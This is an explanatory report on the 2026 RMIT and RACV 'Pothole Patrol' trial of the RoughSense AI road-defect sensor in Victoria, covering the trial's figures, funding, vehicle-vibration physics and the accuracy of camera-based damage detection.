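# The RMIT and RACV trial of AI road-defect detection in Victoria

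## What did RMIT and RACV test, and what did they report?

In August 2026 RMIT University in Melbourne and RACV, a motoring club in the Australian state of Victoria, began a trial of RoughSense, a sensor system that detects road damage from a moving vehicle. RMIT researchers fitted it to one of RACV's roadside-assistance vans on the Mornington Peninsula, south-east of Melbourne. RoughSense combines video, satellite positioning and data on the van's movement, and uses AI to identify potholes, cracks and other faults while the van does its usual work. In October the partners reported more than 300 defects from the first two months. The pilot, called Pothole Patrol, is due to run until January 2027.

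RACV, the Royal Automobile Club of Victoria, sells insurance and provides roadside assistance. It also lobbies governments on behalf of motorists, which it describes as an effort "to improve the lives of all Victorians". Potholes are one of the main subjects of this advocacy. The club's 2026 My Country Road survey drew more than 6,000 responses, and according to Gippsland Times' *RACV survey reveals road safety concerns* (2026), potholes and deteriorating roads were the respondents' biggest road-safety concern in regional Victoria. The survey also produced a ranking of dangerous roads, which RACV's *The most dangerous country roads in Victoria* (2026) presents as a vote by local motorists. Such a vote measures drivers' concerns, but it is weaker evidence of a particular road's physical condition, which RoughSense is meant to record.

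RMIT's wider research on roads includes work on recycled building materials and models of how climate change will affect roads. In RMIT University's *Futureproofing Victorian roads requires governments to think out of the box*, civil engineering lecturer Jaspreet Pooni argued for better monitoring alongside new construction techniques.

### Pavements and their defects

Engineers use "pavement" to mean the layered structure of a road, not a footpath. The lower layers are compacted crushed rock, which spreads the load of each wheel over a wide enough area for the soil underneath to bear it. The surface of busy urban roads is usually asphalt, a mixture of stone and bitumen several centimetres thick. Many country roads in Victoria have only a sprayed seal, a thin film of bitumen with stone chips rolled into it. A seal adds almost no strength, but it gives tyres grip and keeps water out of the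 rock below. Once it lets water through, the rest of the pavement is at risk of damage.

Cracks are often the first visible sign that a road is deteriorating. They form as bitumen hardens and turns brittle with age, clay soils swell and shrink with the seasons, and passing wheels slightly bend the surface. A single crack may run straight across the road or along it, commonly near the edge, where the pavement has the least support. Where traffic has bent an asphalt surface too many times, the cracks join into a net of small polygons that engineers call crocodile cracking. A crack a few millimetres wide doesn't harm a car, and few drivers would notice it, but it lets in rain that later damages the road.

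Ruts are long, shallow depressions along the wheel paths. They form when heavy vehicles press the road's layers down or squeeze material out sideways. An inspector can find a rut's depth by laying a straight bar across it and measuring the gap underneath. Ruts hold water, which makes them hazardous in wet weather, and a deep rut can mean that the layers under the surface have weakened.

A pothole is a hole that goes through the road surface and usually into the rock beneath. Typically, water enters through a crack and softens the base. Wheels then push the water around under pressure, washing out the fine material that held the rock together. The surface loses its support, breaks, and comes away in pieces. Every wheel that hits the edge knocks off a little more, and in wet weather a small pothole can become large within days.

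RMIT and RACV describe cracking, rutting and "emerging potholes" as early signs that RoughSense can identify. They do not define an emerging pothole, but it is presumably a spot where the surface has begun to break up and no proper hole has formed yet. Cracks often develop into potholes, but many stay as they are for years, especially if a maintenance crew seals them. A pothole can also open with little warning where an old patch fails. A crack is therefore a sign of higher risk at that spot, and a pothole may never form there.

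Size also matters, because road managers don't repair every pothole. Most Victorian councils have a road management plan that sets an intervention level, the size or severity at which the council's own rules require a repair. Gordon Sterling, of the defect-detection company Retina Visions, gave a typical example to a conference of Victorian public-works engineers. *What! I don’t have to change my RMP …* (Sterling, 2025) describes a rule that applies to potholes at least 300 millimetres across and 50 millimetres deep. If a system records a pothole without its dimensions, the council can't tell from the record whether it has to make a repair.

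### Who manages the roads

In Victoria, the state transport department is responsible for freeways and arterial roads, the main routes that link towns and carry through traffic. Local councils are responsible for most other public roads, from shopping streets to rural lanes, and have the larger share by length. The same is true nationally. The trade report *Robots to repair roads in $1.2m Aussie partnership* says Australia has more than 800,000 kilometres of roads, most of them locally managed.

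The council on the Mornington Peninsula is Mornington Peninsula Shire. A van crossing the peninsula can pass from a state road to a council road and back in a few minutes, and the driver may not notice. The change matters for repairs because each road manager has its own inspection schedule, intervention levels and budget. Neither RMIT nor RACV manages any of these roads, so somebody else has to decide whether to act on what RoughSense records.

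### The van, the route and the figures

The fullest account of the trial is a release credited to RACV and published by Eco News as *‘Pothole Patrol’ pilot hits the road with AI-powered road defect monitoring* (2026). The van works six days a week and serves the peninsula between Balnarring in the east and Dromana in the west. RoughSense collects data as the patrol drives its normal routes, not a survey route planned by RMIT, so the demand for roadside help largely determines which roads the system covers and how often.

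A working van is already on the road for another reason, so the added cost is mostly the device and the handling of its data. The van also returns to many of the same roads, which a specialist survey vehicle might visit once a year or less. However, coverage is uneven, and a quiet road where no cars break down may get no visits at all.

The published figures cover 21 August to 21 October 2026, from late winter to mid-spring. In that time the system recorded more than 300 defects across about 1,000 kilometres of road. *New pothole detection technology tested on peninsula* (Flinos, 2026), a local newspaper report, also gave a rate of one distinct defect site for every 3.7 kilometres driven.

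The two figures are close but don't quite match. At one site every 3.7 kilometres, 1,000 kilometres of driving would yield about 270 sites. The gap might come from rounding, places with more than one defect, or repeat records of the same defect. The partners have not explained what the 1,000 kilometres measures. A van on a six-day week would have worked roughly 53 days in the period, averaging about 19 kilometres a day, which seems very little for a roadside patrol. The system may have recorded during only part of each shift, or the figure may be the length of road covered, excluding repeat passes.

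They have not published a breakdown by type either, so the total of 300 could be mostly fine cracks or mostly potholes that any driver would notice. Detecting fine cracks would be much closer to the early warning that the partners describe, whereas residents can already report obvious potholes by phone.

Defects turned up most often along the Frankston-Flinders Road corridor, through Tyabb, Hastings, Bittern and Balnarring. This is a state arterial road down the Western Port side of the peninsula, so the transport department, not the shire, would be responsible for many of the repairs. Tyabb, Hastings and Bittern lie north of Balnarring, outside the Balnarring-to-Dromana area that the partners give for the patrol, so the van evidently covers a wider area. The corridor may be in worse condition than other roads, or the van may have driven it more often. The partners have not released a count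 of passes for each road, which would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

Mark Orlando, an RACV patrol driver based in Mornington, flags defects by hand to help validate what the system detects. Amirali Khodadadian Gostar, the RMIT engineer who leads the project, lists "manual driver validation" as a component of RoughSense, along with the sensors, the satellite tracking and the AI. That makes it harder to know how many of the 300 defects the software found on its own. If Orlando's flags are added to the count as well as used for checking, the total may include defects that he spotted and the software missed.

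Orlando's remarks give the practical case for the device. He said that he often sees stretches of road "deteriorating long before they're repaired", and that some defects are hard for motorists to spot in the wet, at night or on unfamiliar roads. The first remark is perhaps more telling, because in the cases he has in mind someone had already noticed the damage and the delay came afterwards.

### Partners, aims and funding

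RMIT leads the research program. Its team integrates the system and develops both the AI that detects defects and the sensor fusion, which combines evidence from several sensors into one judgement. Gostar's co-investigator is Hormoz Marzbani, an associate professor at RMIT. The company MetaSpatial contributes expertise in sensing hardware, system implementation, field testing and data display. Its director, Adam Chabok, says the project combines industry expertise with university research. The release describes MetaSpatial as one of several industry collaborators but names no others. RACV supplied the van and driver, and describes its role as facilitating and supporting the trial.

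RoughSense is still under development, and the people building it are also evaluating it, which is normal for a pilot. Every judgement of the system published so far therefore comes from someone with a stake in it. Gostar called the van "a critical mechanism to test the effectiveness" of the device, but the partners have not yet published a measure of effectiveness, such as the share of reported defects that were real or the share of real defects that the system missed.

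The stated aim is to improve safety and reduce costs by helping road managers move from reactive repairs to "predictive and preventative maintenance". Marzbani said that the technology can detect subtle changes in a road surface before serious defects develop, and that repeat passes had identified worsening potholes. The count of defects helps show whether the system can find them, but it can't support these larger claims. Prediction would require a record of how particular defects changed over time, and a claim about costs would require figures for repairs, which the trial's published results have not included.

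James Williams, RACV's head of public policy, said such solutions "deserve serious consideration" as governments look for ways to improve road maintenance. The release came out in late October, a few weeks before a state election in which potholes had become a prominent issue. In early September, according to Victoria University's *Potholes are annoying & dangerous. Now they’re also political* (2026), the Victorian government had announced an extra $352 million to double its target for pothole repairs, to 500,000 by the end of January 2027. The release both announced a research trial and pressed a long-standing RACV campaign. That doesn't make its figures less accurate, but it may help explain why it covers the technology's promise better than its error rate.

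The partners say the funding came from the "National Road Action Grant", almost certainly a shortened name for the National Road Safety Action Grants Program, a $43.6 million federal scheme. The program pays for measures other than road building, and the Office of Road Safety's *Road safety programs* lists five streams, including Research and Data. According to the Department of Infrastructure's *National Road Safety Action Grants Program Guidelines* (2024), applications closed on 5 May 2024, more than two years before the van began collecting data.

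One project in the Research and Data stream closely matches the trial. The Office of Road Safety's *National Road Safety Action Grants Program* (2025) lists a $1,495,127 grant to RMIT for "Enhancing Road Safety Through Fleet-Based Vehicle Sensor Technology", subtitled "A Strategy for Monitoring Road Conditions in Australia". It is the largest of the stream's 30 grants. An earlier list, which the office issued in February 2025, gives the recipient as RMIT, "formerly Robert Bosch (Australia) Pty Ltd". The project seems to have started with the Australian arm of Bosch, the German engineering company, and moved to RMIT before the grant agreements were final. Bosch does not appear in the partners' account of the trial.

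The link between this grant and Pothole Patrol is inferred from the title, the recipient and the close match in the program's name. No public document confirms it, and the program has a separate Technology and Innovation stream that also funds new road-safety devices. If the link is real, the pilot would be an early step in a larger project, since nearly $1.5 million for "fleet-based" sensing across Australia is a lot for one van on one peninsula. The project would still have to address the harder questions about many vehicles and many road managers.

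### The public record

Almost everything known about the trial comes from the release of 26 October, which news coverage has mostly repeated, sometimes in stronger terms. The partners wrote that the system is capable of identifying early signs of deterioration. A day later, IBTimes UK's *Could AI Spot Road Damage Before It Becomes a Pothole?* (2026) said the trial had used AI to detect such signs "before they develop into potholes". The published figures don't include the result this wording suggests, that the researchers found damage early and established what it would have turned into.

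Flinos's report of 3 November, which gave the rate of one defect site per 3.7 kilometres, appears to be the most recent account with new data. The partners have not announced when they will publish full results, or whether road managers will receive the records of individual defects in the meantime.

Little technical information about RoughSense is available. The partners have named the broad types of data it uses and said that it processes them in real time or, in another passage of the release, "near real time". They have not described the number or placement of the sensors, how often they take readings, or the examples that the researchers used to train the AI. Published research on similar systems is a better guide to how such a device works. That research began well before this trial, with the simplest signal, the movement of the vehicle.

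## What can a van's movement reveal about the road?

As early as the 1920s, highway engineers fitted cars with devices that recorded how far the suspension moved, and used the total as a measure of a road's roughness. The method was cheap, and its results broadly agreed with the engineers' own judgement. However, the devices measured the vehicle's response to the road, so the readings also depended on the vehicle. Two cars could give different readings on the same street, and one car's readings could drift as its suspension wore. Much of the research since then has aimed to separate the road's effect on the readings from the vehicle's.

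Most current systems use an accelerometer, a cheap chip that measures acceleration and comes in every smartphone. RoughSense probably has one too, but this is unconfirmed, because the partners mention only "vehicle movement data" in the release published by Eco News. The idea is well established, and the project's name also has a precedent. In 2008 Eriksson, Girod and colleagues published *The pothole patrol*, a paper on monitoring road surfaces with a mobile sensor network.

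### From a bump to a signal

When a van drives over a bump, the tyre first smooths the road's profile, which is the road's height along the wheel's path. The tyre rests on a patch of road roughly 15 centimetres long, so it bridges narrow gaps and rounds off sharp edges. It also squashes a little, like a stiff spring. The wheel then rises and compresses the softer suspension spring above it, while the damper, or shock absorber, resists the movement. Together the spring and damper push up on the van's body, which is much heavier than the wheel and moves later and less. An accelerometer attached to the body records only this softened movement.

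Engineers describe the process with the quarter-car model, which represents one corner of a vehicle. It has one wheel, one suspension spring, one damper and a share of the body's mass. Newton's second law gives one equation for the body and one for the wheel:

Body: mₛaₛ = −kₛ(zₛ − zᵤ) − c(vₛ − vᵤ)

Wheel: mᵤaᵤ = kₛ(zₛ − zᵤ) + c(vₛ − vᵤ) − kₜ(zᵤ − h)

Here m is mass, z is height above the resting position, v is vertical speed and a is vertical acceleration. The subscript s marks the body, which engineers call the sprung mass, and u marks the wheel and its part of the axle, the unsprung mass. kₛ is the stiffness of the suspension spring, kₜ is the stiffness of the tyre, and c is the strength of the damper. The road affects the motion only through h, its height under the wheel. An accelerometer on the body measures aₛ, and the relation between h and aₛ depends only on the vehicle's properties.

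The model has two natural frequencies. With typical values, the body bounces on its suspension a little more than once a second, and the wheel hops between the road and the body about 11 times a second. Road features that shake the van near either rate produce a strong signal. The suspension absorbs much of the shaking at other rates, which removes information about the road.

Mounting the sensor on the axle avoids some of this loss. *Output-only road roughness identification from vehicle axle accelerations* (2025) describes a method for estimating the road profile from axle movement, using a half-car model with a front and a rear wheel. The researchers checked it against a laser-measured profile, but drove at only 10 and 20 km/h. A patrol van usually travels much faster, and a sensor on its axle would have to survive water, grit and harder knocks.

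### The International Roughness Index

The standard way to make roughness comparable between vehicles is to use the same imaginary car everywhere. The International Roughness Index, or IRI, grew out of an experiment that the World Bank began in Brazil in 1982, and the bank established the index in 1986. Surveyors first measure the road's profile. A computer then simulates a quarter-car travelling over it at 80 km/h, adds up all the movement of the suspension, and divides the total by the distance:

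IRI = (1/L) ∫ |vₛ − vᵤ| dt

L is the length of road, and the integral covers the time the simulated car takes to travel it. Up and down movements both count as positive, so they don't cancel out. The result is usually in metres per kilometre, so an IRI of 2 means the simulated suspension moved a total of 2 metres for each kilometre of road. A perfectly even road would have an IRI of 0, and a pavement with an IRI above about 8 is nearly impassable except at reduced speed.

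Sayers's *On the Calculation of International Roughness Index from Longitudinal Road Profile* (1995) gives the full definition. The simulated vehicle, known as the Golden Car, has fixed ratios of kₛ/mₛ = 63.3, kₜ/mₛ = 653, c/mₛ = 6.0 and mᵤ/mₛ = 0.15, in kilograms, metres and seconds. The name refers to the idea of a golden reference instrument kept in a vault. Sayers notes that the car's damping is much stronger than that of most vehicles, so it doesn't represent an average car. The researchers chose this damping because it made the index agree better with a wide variety of existing instruments. Before the simulation, the computer averages the profile over 250 millimetres, partly to imitate how a tyre smooths out small features.

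The index describes a stretch of road and is a poor detector of single defects. It responds mainly to undulations between about 1.2 and 30 metres long, whereas many potholes are well under a metre across. If a pothole adds 5 centimetres of suspension movement, it raises the IRI by about 0.5 over a 100-metre section but by only 0.05 over a kilometre. A road with a good IRI can therefore still have a dangerous pothole, and undulations can give a road without potholes a poor IRI.

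A van with an accelerometer can only estimate IRI from its own movement, because it has no independent record of the road's profile. A simpler detector can use the same data to look for sudden jolts and ignore IRI. RMIT hasn't said whether RoughSense uses either method, but the distinction matters when reading the research because a method that measures average roughness well won't necessarily find potholes.

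### Speed and sampling

The van's speed determines how quickly it meets each feature of the road. For a series of waves of length λ, a van travelling at speed V moves up and down at the frequency

f = V/λ

At 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres a second, 14-metre waves in the road surface shake the van 1.2 times a second, close to the rate at which its body naturally bounces. Waves 1.5 metres long shake it 11 times a second, close to the rate at which its wheels hop. At a different speed, different wavelengths have these effects.

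At 60 km/h, a pothole 30 centimetres long passes under a wheel in about 0.018 seconds. A sensor that takes 100 readings a second would take about two in that time, and one that takes 50 might take none. A 30-centimetre wave at that speed has a frequency of about 56 cycles a second, and capturing a wave requires more than two readings per cycle. At 100 readings a second, any vibration above 50 cycles a second is lost or appears as a slower one.

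The van keeps shaking after it has left the pothole. The wheel hops for perhaps a fifth of a second, and the body may bounce for a second or more. Even a fairly slow sensor can record this movement, so it can register that the van hit something. The movement is much less useful for identifying the shape of the object, because a pothole, a sunken drain cover and a badly finished patch can all leave the van bouncing in much the same way.

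Speed also changes the strength of the signal. If a wheel moving at speed V follows a wave of length λ that rises and falls by A on either side of the average, its greatest vertical acceleration is A(2πV/λ)². Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the acceleration. For a wave 3 metres long with A equal to 1 millimetre, it is about 0.85 metres per second squared at 50 km/h and 3.4 at 100 km/h. The increase inside a real vehicle is smaller because the suspension filters the movement. *Evaluation framework for smartphone-based road roughness index estimation systems* (Yu, Fang and Wix, 2023) cites an earlier study in which acceleration rose by 93% between 30 and 80 km/h. That is still enough to make a mediocre road at highway speed look as rough as a bad one in a 40 km/h zone.

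Dividing the signal by a speed factor can't fully solve this. Karamihas's *Relationship Between IRI and Vehicle Dynamic Response to Road Roughness* shows that simulating the Golden Car at a different speed can change the rank order of pavements. One road may have mostly long waves and another mostly short ones, and the speed determines which kind disturbs the car more. A good correction therefore has to account for the mix of wavelengths on the road as well as the van's speed.

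### The vehicle's part in the signal

A patrol van's load can vary as its driver uses up parts and restocks. In the quarter-car model, 10% more mass on the same spring lowers the body's bounce frequency by about 5%. Higher tyre pressure makes the tyre stiffer, and an old damper lets the body bounce for longer. Even small changes in these properties can matter if researchers want to compare small differences between passes weeks apart.

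The sensor's position along the van also affects what it records, through what Karamihas calls wheelbase filtering. If a van with 3 metres between its axles drives over waves in the road 6 metres long, its rear wheels are in a trough whenever its front wheels are on a crest. The van rocks like a seesaw, so a sensor over the front axle records strong vertical movement while one halfway between the axles records very little. With waves 3 metres long, both axles rise together and the middle moves as much as the ends.

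The phone holder can also distort the readings of phone-based systems. Researchers from Monash University and NTRO, an Australian transport research organisation, tested four types of holder on a laboratory vibration machine. NTRO's *Characterising pavement roughness using smartphone-collected vehicle response data* reports that the holders amplified vibrations between 7 and 20 cycles a second and weakened those above 30. Holders with short and medium arms responded most strongly at around 17 cycles a second, one with a long arm at 9 and one with a flexible arm at 7. The team used these results to correct the signal in each frequency band, which made the holders' readings much more similar in a road test, though some differences remained. A purpose-built device such as RoughSense can avoid most of this distortion if mounted rigidly on the van.

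Engineers have several ways to correct for the vehicle. The simplest is to drive it over sections of known IRI and fit a formula that converts its vibration into IRI, but the formula may fail if the vehicle, mounting or speed changes. Engineers can also estimate the vehicle's properties as part of the calculation. The phone app iDRIMS calculates one road profile from the front wheels and one from the rear. Since both pairs of wheels should have crossed the same road, the app adjusts its estimates of the vehicle's mass and suspension until the two profiles match as closely as possible.

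Researchers also train neural networks to estimate IRI from vibration data and details such as speed and vehicle type. The training uses IRI values from a trusted instrument, which are expensive to collect. In *Estimate Road Roughness Using Smartphone Response Data*, Yu, Sang and colleagues (2024) therefore added ordinary drivers' data, which had no reference values, to the training and got a lower error than with the reference data alone.

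A system for finding potholes may not need IRI. *Edge-Cloud Collaborative Pothole Detection via Onboard Event Screening and Federated Temporal Segmentation* (2026) describes a fleet in which a device on each vehicle models that vehicle's normal vibration and uses the model to screen for possible potholes. This suits a trial with one van because it doesn't require comparison with other vehicles. But the van's load and speed still vary, and a model built on smooth arterial roads might produce many false alarms on a rough lane.

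### How accurate are these measurements?

The most useful test for Victoria is by Yu, Fang and Wix, who compared three commercial phone apps with an inertial profiler on two Melbourne roads. An inertial profiler is a survey vehicle that measures the road surface with lasers and uses accelerometers to subtract its own movement. This one belonged to the Australian Road Research Board and was in regular use on Victorian roads. The team drove a Ford Ranger ute and a Volkswagen Golf at three steady speeds on each road, with phones on the windscreen and dashboard. They repeated each run five times and compared the results in 100-metre sections.

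On repeated runs, the profiler's readings varied by an average of 2.3% on the asphalt road and 4.5% on the gravel one. The apps' readings varied by 7% to 29%, depending on the app and the set-up. As the car went faster, estimates from Roadroid rose, those from TotalPave fell, and those from iDRIMS stayed about the same but were generally too low.

The team measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in the profiler's values that a straight-line fit to the app's estimates explains. A perfect fit has an R² of 1. The best result on asphalt was 0.73, while on gravel all three apps scored below 0.35 and tended to overestimate roughness by 60% to 100%. The test used cruise control on roads without traffic lights, so the driving was steadier than that of a roadside patrol, which brakes, turns and waits in traffic.

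The same research group then used a neural network that took vehicle type, phone mounting and speed into account. Monash University's *Cars carrying smartphones help cities spot rough roads sooner* describes about 25 vehicles of different types, with phones in different positions, driven on Melbourne roads over two months. The group also tried collecting data from 22 student drivers. Against ground-truth IRI, the network's estimates had an R² of 0.79 and a root-mean-square error of 0.60, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors.

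An error of 0.60 is modest on a very rough road but large on a good one. Most sections of the asphalt road in the earlier test had an IRI between 1 and 3, so an error that size could make a sound section look mediocre. It is also slightly larger than the effect of the imaginary pothole above on a 100-metre section. The R² of 0.79 can be compared only loosely with the apps' lower results, because R² tends to be higher when a test includes a wider range of roads. The published accuracy figures are for average roughness and don't include the share of potholes that the phones would detect, although the university's article opens by suggesting that potholes could become "a thing of the past".

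Later work by the group, summarised in NTRO's article, estimated the road profile itself from the movement of the vehicle's body and details of its weight and suspension. For a sedan and an SUV on the same kilometre of road, R² was between 0.58 and 0.65 in 10-metre sections, and the best overall figure was 0.72. The researchers used real speeds and road profiles but simulated the vehicles' responses, which made the test easier than one with a working van would be. The estimates for both vehicles also had a large error at the same point, about 650 metres along.

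Other tests have been less encouraging. In *An Experiment on Measurement of Pavement Roughness via Android-Based Smartphones*, Thiandee, Witchayangkoon and colleagues (2019) carried three phones and a laser profiler in one vehicle along 9 kilometres of Thai expressway. They found little relationship between the phones' acceleration and IRI, and the three phones gave different values.

Software alone can cause large differences in roughness estimates. Certad, Aghanouri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Assessment of Road Roughness Using Smartphone Applications, Acceleration, and Passenger Ratings*, ran two apps on one phone during a 1,700-kilometre round trip from Linz in Austria to Cluj in Romania. The average IRI was 1.15 from one app and 4.26 from the other. The two sets of estimates tended to rise and fall together, but their agreement was only 0.15 to 0.41 on a statistical measure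 where 1 means identical values. The team had no reference profiler, so they couldn't tell which app was more accurate.

Certad and colleagues also fixed a more precise motion sensor to the car's chassis and took 200 readings a second. They say in their abstract that its data confirmed the link between IRI and vertical acceleration, but the correlations in their detailed results were inconsistent and in some conditions negative. The apps' formulas are secret, so the cause is hard to identify. A road manager who received only a roughness score from such an app would have the same difficulty.

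Figures for detecting potholes from movement can look much better, but the tests are often very small. *Real-time pothole detection with onboard sensors and camera on vehicles* (2025) tested an accelerometer and gyroscope on 26 drives over potholes and 26 on plain road. It reports one missed pothole and a failure rate of 1.9%, which is correct for 52 examples, although the text also gives the total as 102. There were no false alarms, but 26 examples of plain road are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent.

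Even a low false-alarm rate would matter on a working van, because nearly all of its driving is on road without potholes. If software checked the signal once a second and wrongly reported a pothole 1% of the time, it would produce 36 false reports an hour. The trial's published total was just over 300 defects in about 1,000 kilometres, or about 15 an hour at an average of 50 km/h. A practical detector therefore needs a false-alarm rate far below 1%, or a second source of evidence to reject the errors.

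### Blind spots and early detection

Some false alarms come from the driving. Ahmed (2026), in *Smartphone-based assessment of road surface roughness using accelerometer data and GIS mapping*, drove around a university campus in Northern Cyprus with a phone in the car and calculated the average strength of the phone's vertical acceleration in blocks of 50 readings, or about one second. The score rose briefly on slopes and curves, probably because the car was tilting or changing speed. Speed bumps also raised it, although they aren't defects. Ahmed had no reference instrument and made no systematic visual survey afterwards, so an error rate can't be calculated from the study.

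Missed defects are a bigger problem for early warning, and cracks are the clearest example. A tyre almost completely bridges a crack 3 millimetres wide and 10 millimetres deep that runs straight across the road. Averaging the profile over 250 millimetres, as in the IRI calculation, reduces the crack to a dip of only 0.12 millimetres. Sayers considers a resolution of 0.5 millimetres fine enough for measuring IRI on any road, so the crack would be lost even in a very good profile. Inside a moving van, engine vibrations and the normal texture of the road would hide its effect. Cracks with broken or raised edges might produce a signal, but by then the damage is past its earliest stage.

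A wheel must also pass over a defect for the accelerometer to register it. The van's two tyre tracks together cover less than half a metre of a lane that is typically more than 3 metres wide. Traffic does much of its damage in the wheel paths, where the van's tyres usually run, but the van can pass cracks at the edge of the road and holes in the middle of the lane many times without hitting them. A careful patrol driver would also steer around potholes when possible, so the accelerometer would tend to miss the most visible ones.

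Rutting is hard to detect for a different reason. An accelerometer responds to changes in height along the direction of travel, and a wheel running along a rut of constant depth stays at a constant height, so even a deep rut may produce almost no signal. Real ruts vary in depth, and the van may lurch as it enters or leaves one. Those movements can be signs of rutting, but they don't show how deep it is.

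The van's movement also reveals little about the size of a pothole. *From Cloud to Edge* (2026), a paper on warning drivers about potholes, lists this as a general weakness of vibration methods, along with detecting a pothole only after a wheel has hit it. A rough calculation with the Golden Car values shows that when a wheel passes over a hole 30 centimetres long at 60 km/h, the suspension can push it down only about 1 centimetre before it reaches the far edge. At 30 km/h, it can push the wheel down about 3 centimetres. A hole 5 centimetres deep could therefore produce much the same jolt as one 8 centimetres deep. A typical council rule requires repairs at a depth of 5 centimetres, so accelerometer data alone couldn't show whether the council had to act.

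Motion sensing may reveal damage before a pothole forms. Ahmed found several areas with moderate roughness scores and no visible surface damage. Water or traffic can weaken the lower layers of a pavement and make the surface uneven while it is still intact, and a van might record that unevenness before an inspector noticed anything. However, Ahmed didn't investigate what lay under those areas or return to see whether they got worse. The roughness may have been an early sign of damage, or the road may have been uneven since it was built.

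The partners say RoughSense can identify early signs of road damage, including emerging potholes, rutting and fine cracks. Movement data could plausibly reveal an emerging pothole once it is large enough for a tyre to drop into, and might give indirect evidence of rutting. Fine cracks barely show up in this data, so if RoughSense can reliably find them, nearly all of the evidence must come from its video.

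## What does the camera add, and how are the signals combined?

A forward-facing camera can record the full width of the lane, including cracks at the edge and potholes that the driver steers around. Its pictures also show the type of defect, which is rarely clear from a jolt. In most published systems, a neural network trained on thousands of labelled road photographs analyses the pictures, though RMIT hasn't said whether RoughSense uses one.

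### How the software learns to find damage

People first draw a box around every defect in the photographs and record its type. The network then processes the photographs in small batches and predicts its own boxes, which are close to random at first. After each batch, a formula called the loss measures how far the network's boxes and types are from the human labels, and the training program slightly changes the network's internal numbers to reduce the loss. The program usually goes through the whole collection dozens of times. Researchers also add flipped, tilted and recoloured copies of the photographs so that the network works better with different cameras and light.

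Training a network no longer takes much computing. Satheesan, Li and Chapman (2026), in *Multi-Sensor Spatial Data Fusion for Road Condition Monitoring Digital Twins*, trained a small one from the widely used YOLO family in under two hours. Labelling the photographs takes more work, because someone has to examine each one, and two people may disagree about where a faint crack ends.

The trained network takes a new picture and outputs a list of boxes, each with a defect type and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A simple program then discards boxes with low scores and, where several boxes cover the same spot, keeps the one with the highest score. Satheesan and colleagues set the minimum score at 0.25. Other networks label individual pixels to produce an outline, which gives a better idea of a pothole's shape and area.

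A confidence score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance that the defect is real. For the first network built for *ResiliFlow* (2026), a project on monitoring transport infrastructure, confidence differed from the share of correct predictions by about 12 percentage points on average. Engineers can correct for such a gap with enough checked examples from the roads being assessed.

### Precision, recall and the overlap rule

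Precision is the share of reported defects that are real, and recall is the share of real defects that the system reports. If TP is the number of correct reports, FP the number of false ones and FN the number of real defects that the system missed, then:

Precision = TP/(TP + FP)

Recall = TP/(TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

Satheesan and colleagues' network had a precision of 73% and a recall of 66%. For every 100 labelled defects, it found 66 and reported about 24 that weren't there. Its F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low, was 69%.

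A higher minimum confidence usually raises precision and lowers recall. Satheesan and colleagues favoured precision, because a false report can send out a maintenance crew unnecessarily. Designers of an early-warning system might accept more false reports to miss fewer cracks.

The box that a network draws around a defect rarely matches the human label exactly, so researchers usually judge it by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An IoU of at least 0.5 normally counts as a match. A box of the right size can be off to one side by up to a third of its width and still pass, which leaves little room for error on thin defects. If a box 10 pixels wide around a lengthwise crack is 4 pixels too far to the left, its IoU is 0.43 and it fails, even though a road crew would have no trouble finding the crack.

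Most papers summarise their results as mAP50. *WildRoadBench* (2026), a test of road-damage detection in aerial pictures, describes the usual calculation. It ranks the boxes by confidence, matches them to the labels at an IoU of 0.5, and reduces the resulting precision-recall curve to one number for each defect type. The mAP50 is the mean of these numbers, and a perfect score is 1. Because mAP50 reflects the whole range of confidence thresholds and a working system uses only one, a mAP50 of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of reports are correct.

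These scores count boxes in single photographs, but a road manager wants to know which places on the road have defects. A van's camera usually films the same pothole in several frames, so the software can miss it in one and find it in the next. The software also has several chances to mistake the same shadow for a pothole. Precision and recall for defect sites can therefore differ a lot from the published figures.

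### How accurate is current software?

For several years, the main public test of road-defect detection was RDD2022, a collection of 47,420 road photographs from six countries, not including Australia. Its creators released it in 2022 as part of an international competition, with labels for lengthwise cracks, crosswise cracks, crocodile cracking and potholes. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes in a survey of such datasets that RDD2022 also includes pictures of undamaged road.

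Researchers still train networks on RDD2022, sometimes leaving out information that a road manager would want. *StripRFNet* (2025) describes a network trained on the dataset's Chinese photographs without their label for repairs, which the competitions had also removed. A network trained this way can't identify a dark line as a sealed crack, so it can only classify the line as a crack or ignore it.

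*YOLO26-RD* (2026) shows that testing a detector on photographs used to develop it can easily inflate its score. The new network scored 0.809 on the 504 photographs its developers had used to choose its best version. On 551 photographs they had not used for any decision, it scored 0.738 overall and 0.650 for cracks. Its lead over a standard network shrank from 0.031 to 0.004, which is too small to be meaningful.

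Gostar, who leads the RoughSense project, co-wrote *RMR-P* (Ghorbani, Gostar and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a standard detector on two public collections, one of potholes (IVCNZ) and one of potholes, cracks and maintenance holes (PCM). They acknowledge support from the project on fleet-based vehicle sensors that the Office of Road Safety lists among its grants to RMIT. That makes it more likely that the same grant pays for Pothole Patrol, but the paper mentions neither the pilot nor RoughSense.

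| Source | What the labels cover | mAP50 |
|---|---|---|
| *YOLO26-RD* | Cracks and other road damage | 0.738 |
| Satheesan and colleagues | Four kinds of crack, potholes and repairs, from three public collections | 0.689 |
| Ghorbani and colleagues, IVCNZ | Potholes | 0.652 |
| Ghorbani and colleagues, PCM | Potholes, cracks and maintenance holes | 0.541 |
| *ResiliFlow*, best network | Visible damage to roads, footpaths and kerbs | 0.525 |

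The table shows that moderate scores are still common in 2026, even when the test photographs resemble those used in training. It doesn't rank the networks, because each test used different photographs and labels.

### New roads, poor pictures and look-alikes

Scores can fall sharply when the roads, the camera or the labelling style changes. *PROBE* (2025) reports that the RT-DETR detector scored 87.7% on a dataset similar to its training pictures, but 43.1% on a second dataset and 24.2% on a third. Camera height, picture quality and the annotators' habits could matter at least as much as the country. PROBE's own network, trained with Japanese labels, scored 89.5% on Indian roads and 88.7% on Czech ones from the same family of datasets, but only 38.1% on the dataset where RT-DETR scored 24.2%.

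A modest number of local labels can improve a detector's accuracy. When the researchers gave a standard detector labels for 10% of the new dataset's training pictures, its score rose from 42.5% to 50.5%. The defects that Mark Orlando flags from the RACV van could provide such labels if RMIT matched them to the video.

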